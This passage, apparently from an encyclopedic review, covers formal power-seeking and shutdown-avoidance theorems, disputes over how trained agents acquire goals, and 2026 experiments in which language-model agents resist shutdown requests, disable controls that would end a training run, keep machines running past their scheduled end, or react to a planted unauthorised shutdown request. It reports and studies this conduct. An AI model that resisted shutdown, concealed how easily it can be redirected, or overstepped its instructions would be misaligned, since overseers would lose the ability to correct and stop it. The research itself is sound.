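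The proofs cover only the simple rules, the bandit learner and agents that find the best final screen or inventory. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals. For the second claim, they offer the analogy that changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. They also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches a retargetable one will show the same tendency after a finite time.

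DQN's failure shows that an algorithm must be able to find an outcome before a reward can direct an agent to it. Finding the outcome may not be enough, because the theorem requires certain permutations to redirect every parameter that favours *A*. A method that can train robots to clean any room or cook any meal might still fail this condition if it learns nothing from the noise-like reward functions that make up most of an orbit. Restricting the theorem to sensible reward functions avoids this problem, but then requires showing that the permutations stay within the restricted set.

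Better training might also make agents more likely to pursue what people intend. Thorstad accepts that agents can learn the wrong goal, as when one trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys instead. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence of how an agent would act on its own, but it shows that a model can recognise an unacceptable way of achieving a stated goal.

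### Reward and what a network pursues

In a 2022 essay about reinforcement learning methods that adjust an agent's policy directly, Turner argued that an agent trained with reward need not want reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, if someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that help the robot notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

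Turner argues that training can select agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people whose main goal is genetic fitness. For example, if the rewarded goal is always the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

He also rejects arguments from proofs that some algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. Those proofs rely on very thorough exploration, and an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself. This limits what the bandit example can show about real agents, because its learner can safely try all five actions.

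The argument remains disputed. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online request for proofs or experiments, the pseudonymous writer Gwern maintains that a broad range of algorithms produce agents that optimise reward. Turner now thinks this is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce an agent that reliably puts reward ahead of completing its task.

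The retargetability theorem holds either way, because it makes no assumption about what reward does inside a network. The results about simple rules also hold, as claims about agents that already choose by expected utility. Turner thinks the 2022 paper is informative about agents that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a decision will produce. He also thinks it has a chance of applying to realistic training, unlike the 2021 paper. He says it still contains the earlier paper's mistake about reward, but in a less severe form, partly because he edited it after recognising the problem.

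His argument does weaken the inference from a permuted reward to a permuted goal. Swapping the rewards for the key and the sword changes the agent's feedback, but the goal it learns also depends on what it encountered and did during training. Thorstad likewise distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever a network comes to optimise internally. He adds that an agent capable of disempowering humanity would probably have much more complex internal processes than simple models of reinforcement learning describe.

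The theorem can still apply to training without any claim about the agent's internal goals, if changing the reward changes the agent's behaviour in the required way. Turner has proposed testing this by training agents on many reward functions in simulated environments. However, he warns that capable agents might hide how easily training can redirect them, so that people would be more willing to deploy them.

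## Shutdown avoidance and the goals an agent may have learned

Many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour afterwards. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied the retargetability theorem to the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Their parameter is the goal the agent ends up with, written as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. They conclude that if training picks one of these goals at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation.

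### The training-compatible goal set

The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's learned action is optimal in each state it visited during training. The definition does not directly limit the values of states that the agent never visited.

Krakovna and Kramár's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore require the same moves, so both goals belong to the set. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent this way and then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

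### The swap

Suppose the agent now faces a state that never came up in training, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others keep it running. Shutting down earns it the shutdown state's reward once and nothing more, while continuing lets it reach recurrent states, which it is certain to revisit under some policy, and collect their rewards repeatedly.

The proof starts with a goal under which shutdown is optimal and swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state. Neither state occurred in training, so Krakovna and Kramár conclude that the new goal is still in the set. Whether the new goal makes the agent avoid shutdown depends on how soon and how often it can visit the recurrent state. They measure this with a discounted visit count:

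*V* = expected sum of γ^(*t* − 1) over all steps *t* at which the agent is in the recurrent state.

A visit at the first step, when shutdown would also yield reward, counts as 1. A visit one step later counts as γ, the discount factor, and so on.

Suppose *V* is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least *V* times that of the recurrent state, so it is the larger of the two. After the swap, carrying on is worth *V* times the larger reward and shutting down is worth only the smaller one, so the agent carries on. If *V* is less than 1, the agent may still shut down after the swap. For example, if *V* is 1/2, the shutdown reward is 4 and the recurrent reward is 3, the agent shuts down both before the swap (4 against 1.5) and after it (3 against 2).

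Each recurrent state with a visit count above 1 qualifies for a separate swap. After a swap, the state that received the shutdown reward has the highest reward of all the qualifying states. That state is different for each swap, so no two swaps can produce the same goal. With *n* qualifying states, the agent's choice is therefore *n*-fold retargetable. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown, if ties count as before.

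For example, suppose the agent can take one of two separate routes, first reaching state X at step 3 or state Y at step 10, and can stay in either state for good. If the agent reaches a state at step *k* and never leaves, the visit count for that state is γ^(*k* − 1)/(1 − γ). This count rises above 1 at a discount factor of about 0.62 for X and about 0.82 for Y.

| Discount factor | Visit count of X | Visit count of Y | *n* | Guaranteed share avoiding shutdown |
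|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 3.87 | 2 | 2/3 |

These shares are minimums. Suppose the rewards 10, 5 and 0 go to shutdown, X and Y in some order, and all other states are worth 0. At a discount factor of 0.7, three of the six possible orders lead to shutdown, the most the guarantee allows, while at 0.9 none do.

As the discount factor approaches 1, the visit count of every recurrent state grows without limit, so *n* approaches the number of recurrent states the agent can reach. This brings back the Dreamland problem, because a modeller who divides one room into a hundred recurrent states raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 100/101.

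### What the proof assumes

Krakovna and Kramár list six simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

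The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that is penalized for every step it keeps running may prefer to stop. The random choice needs a more exact definition, since the set can contain infinitely many reward functions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) suggests allowing only a finite range of reward values.

The proof also relies on three conditions missing from this list. The following analysis of the proof is not in Krakovna and Kramár's paper.

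The result requires the agent to pursue its learned goal competently in the new state. Clark describes the result as replacing the idealised assumption of optimality with one of training-compatibility, but the proof needs both, because it shows that an *optimal* policy for the swapped goal avoids shutdown. An agent whose goal is to reach X but can't find the way might still shut down. The CoinRun agent kept its skills when the coin moved, but its new levels closely resembled the old ones.

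The shutdown reward must also come only once. In the 2021 model, an agent that has shut down stays in that state and collects its reward at every step. Under that convention, the swap can fail at any fixed discount factor below 1. At 0.9, for example, shutdown would have a visit count of 10, against 8.1 for X. With rewards of 10 for shutdown and 9.5 for X, the agent shuts down both before the swap (100 against about 77) and after it (95 against 81). The 2021 argument avoids this problem by comparing average rewards, which a two-step delay does not affect.

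Finally, the proof works only if no action the agent passed up in training can lead to a state whose reward is swapped. Suppose that at a fork in training the agent always turned left, towards a prize worth 5. Turning right would have taken it to X, where it could have stayed for a reward of only 0.1. If the swap gives X a shutdown reward of 10, turning right becomes the better choice. The agent's behaviour in training is then not optimal for the swapped goal, so that goal is not in the set. Krakovna and Kramár rule out paths from the new state back to the training states, but not paths from the training states to the new state.

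### The argument over random goals

Turner disputed the second assumption in an online discussion with Krakovna. His main evidence was a neural network that navigates mazes to find cheese, which he and several colleagues had studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023). In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

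The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the decision point to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The network therefore seems to pursue different goals in different circumstances. The researchers could also partly steer it by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of its computation. They call the network's goal representations "retargetable", meaning that a person can redirect the network after training, which is different from the theorem's condition.

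Turner argued that drawing a goal at random from the training-compatible set predicts this behaviour badly. A goal in the set could reward anything in the new mazes, such as standing on the bottom-left square. Most of these goals have nothing to do with cheese or the top-right corner, so a random draw would almost never produce what the network did. Turner's less formal hypothesis was that networks develop motivations related to things that regularly accompanied reward in training. From this he predicted, before seeing the results, that the network would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes head for the corner.

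A commenter called Daniel defended the result. He pointed out that several influences can shape the network's decisions, and it need not contain anything that looks like a reward function, as long as it acts optimally for one. Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, but that this does not help predict behaviour in advance.

Krakovna agreed with Daniel, and she also agreed with Turner that the set does not generally predict how a network will behave in new situations. She claimed that one can predict power-seeking even without being able to predict the goal, because so many of the possible goals favour it. Turner accepted that this follows from her assumptions, but he did not accept that they are likely to hold. He still thought power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons. He also wrote that he regretted each of the thousands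 of hours he had spent on his power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers.

Krakovna's reply does not strictly require goals to be drawn uniformly, because a large majority can outweigh some bias towards shutdown. With a hundred qualifying states, avoidance stays more likely than not until each goal that favours shutdown is 100 times as likely as each of its partners. But the maze network shows that training can settle on a few goals out of an enormous number, so the bias could easily exceed that ratio, or favour avoidance instead.

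Thorstad gives a reason to expect training to favour some goals heavily. If training placed no constraint on new situations, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to leave it alone. Real agents learn general features such as theft, so they may recognise a new shutdown request as similar to earlier ones. The outcome then depends on what training taught the agent about such requests. Thorstad accepts that current training might give agents little experience of shutdown requests, but says that Krakovna and Kramár's model does not show this.

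### Turner's case against counting

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, extended his criticism to counting arguments in general. He criticized a counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to share people's aims while pursuing its own. According to this argument, many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well for the right reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer.

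Turner quotes a parallel argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. There are vastly more ways for a network to memorise its training examples than to learn addition, because a network that only memorises can give any answer to problems it has never seen, while one that has learned to add must give the right answer. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million four-digit addition problems. Nearly every function that fits those 992 examples gets most of the other problems wrong, so counting these functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

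He suggests that a better argument would count the settings of a network's parameters that produce each kind of behaviour. Researchers don't yet understand networks well enough to do this. In a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names his 2021 and 2022 papers as examples.

The parallel counts against Krakovna and Kramár's random draw, which also treats behaviour outside training as unconstrained. Its implications for their swaps are less clear. Memorising is a far more complicated solution than adding, which may be why training doesn't produce it. A goal that assigns high value to X is not obviously more complicated than one that assigns high value to shutdown, so a preference for simple solutions might not favour either. Turner's argument removes a reason to expect shutdown avoidance without giving a reason to expect the opposite. He also excludes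 systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, which are the systems the theorem is about.

### When willingness to shut down survives a change

Krakovna and Kramár consider an agent in an entirely new part of its environment. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two results about how an agent that was willing to shut down behaves after a small change.

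One result concerns agents that act almost optimally for a known reward function. Suppose that every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down within *N* steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down within *N* + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states match up so that the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states.

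This result has an exception that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose the changed environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that the agent has a small chance of leaving it at each step. The original and changed environments are almost the same by the measure of similarity, but an almost optimal agent waits in the new state until it can leave, and never shuts down. In their formal example, the change also redirects every route to real shutdown into the lookalike state, so the agent's only choice is whether to try to leave. Gunter and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that no other state be too similar to shutdown.

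Their other result covers fixed policies, including language models, whose responses change smoothly as their input changes. It limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the environment changes. The limit can be very loose, depending on a number λ between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the agent tends to take a long time to shut down. With a single shutdown state and λ at 0.9, the limit allows the probability to fall by up to 110 times the size of the change. At 0.99, the factor is 10,100.

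Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. In their model, an agent that resists shutdown at first but shuts down later still counts as safe. The problem may be harder with more capable language models, because they can better tell testing from real use, so the two situations are less similar to them.

### Shutdown tests on language-model agents

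In the discussion with Turner, Krakovna said that her result assumes standard reinforcement learning and is not meant for language models, although some version might hold for fine-tuned ones. Two experimental studies from 2026 nevertheless cite it as part of the theory behind their tests.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents working on software tasks and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

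The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, had the highest rate in any single setting, at 11.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Some of this resistance may be caution about fake requests. In a smaller run without the signature check, Qwen's highest rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5 went from 0% to 23% on the same tasks. The researchers also hid an unauthorised shutdown request in a file, which the models should have ignored. Qwen never stopped, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. But in the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the source does not explain all of the resistance. Some models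 wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied whether agents take useful shortcuts that their instructions usually forbid. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each in eight versions. Two of the tasks involve shutdown. In one, the agent can disable the controls that are about to end a training run, and in the other it can keep a virtual machine running past its scheduled end. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%) across all seven tasks, so this figure is not a rate of shutdown resistance. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases.

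In the basic version, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Blocking the approved way of finishing the task raised this to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In two other versions the rules permitted the shortcut, and models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task but in under 1% when it did not. This suggests that the shortcut's usefulness affects whether models take it, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

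Unclear instructions can also lead to behaviour that looks like resistance. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models kept solving maths problems after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared when they told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Models may also play a role or recognise that they are in a test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating reflects limits in the studies, such as artificial settings, and does not estimate how likely the behaviour is.

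Neither of the 2026 experiments tests the theorem. A test would need many agents that behave alike in training but have learned different goals. Researchers would put them in a new state, count how many avoid shutdown, and see whether the share rises with the number of recurrent states within reach. The experiments instead gave models their tasks in the instructions and varied the circumstances. A low rate of resistance does not refute the theorem, because developers may have trained the models to obey shutdown requests, and a random draw of goals does not account for that training. Nor would a high rate confirm it, since a model might resist only to finish its assigned task.

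Biyani and colleagues point out that agents that learned misaligned goals in training might resist shutdown more than the paper's results suggest. They propose running the same test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to be misaligned.
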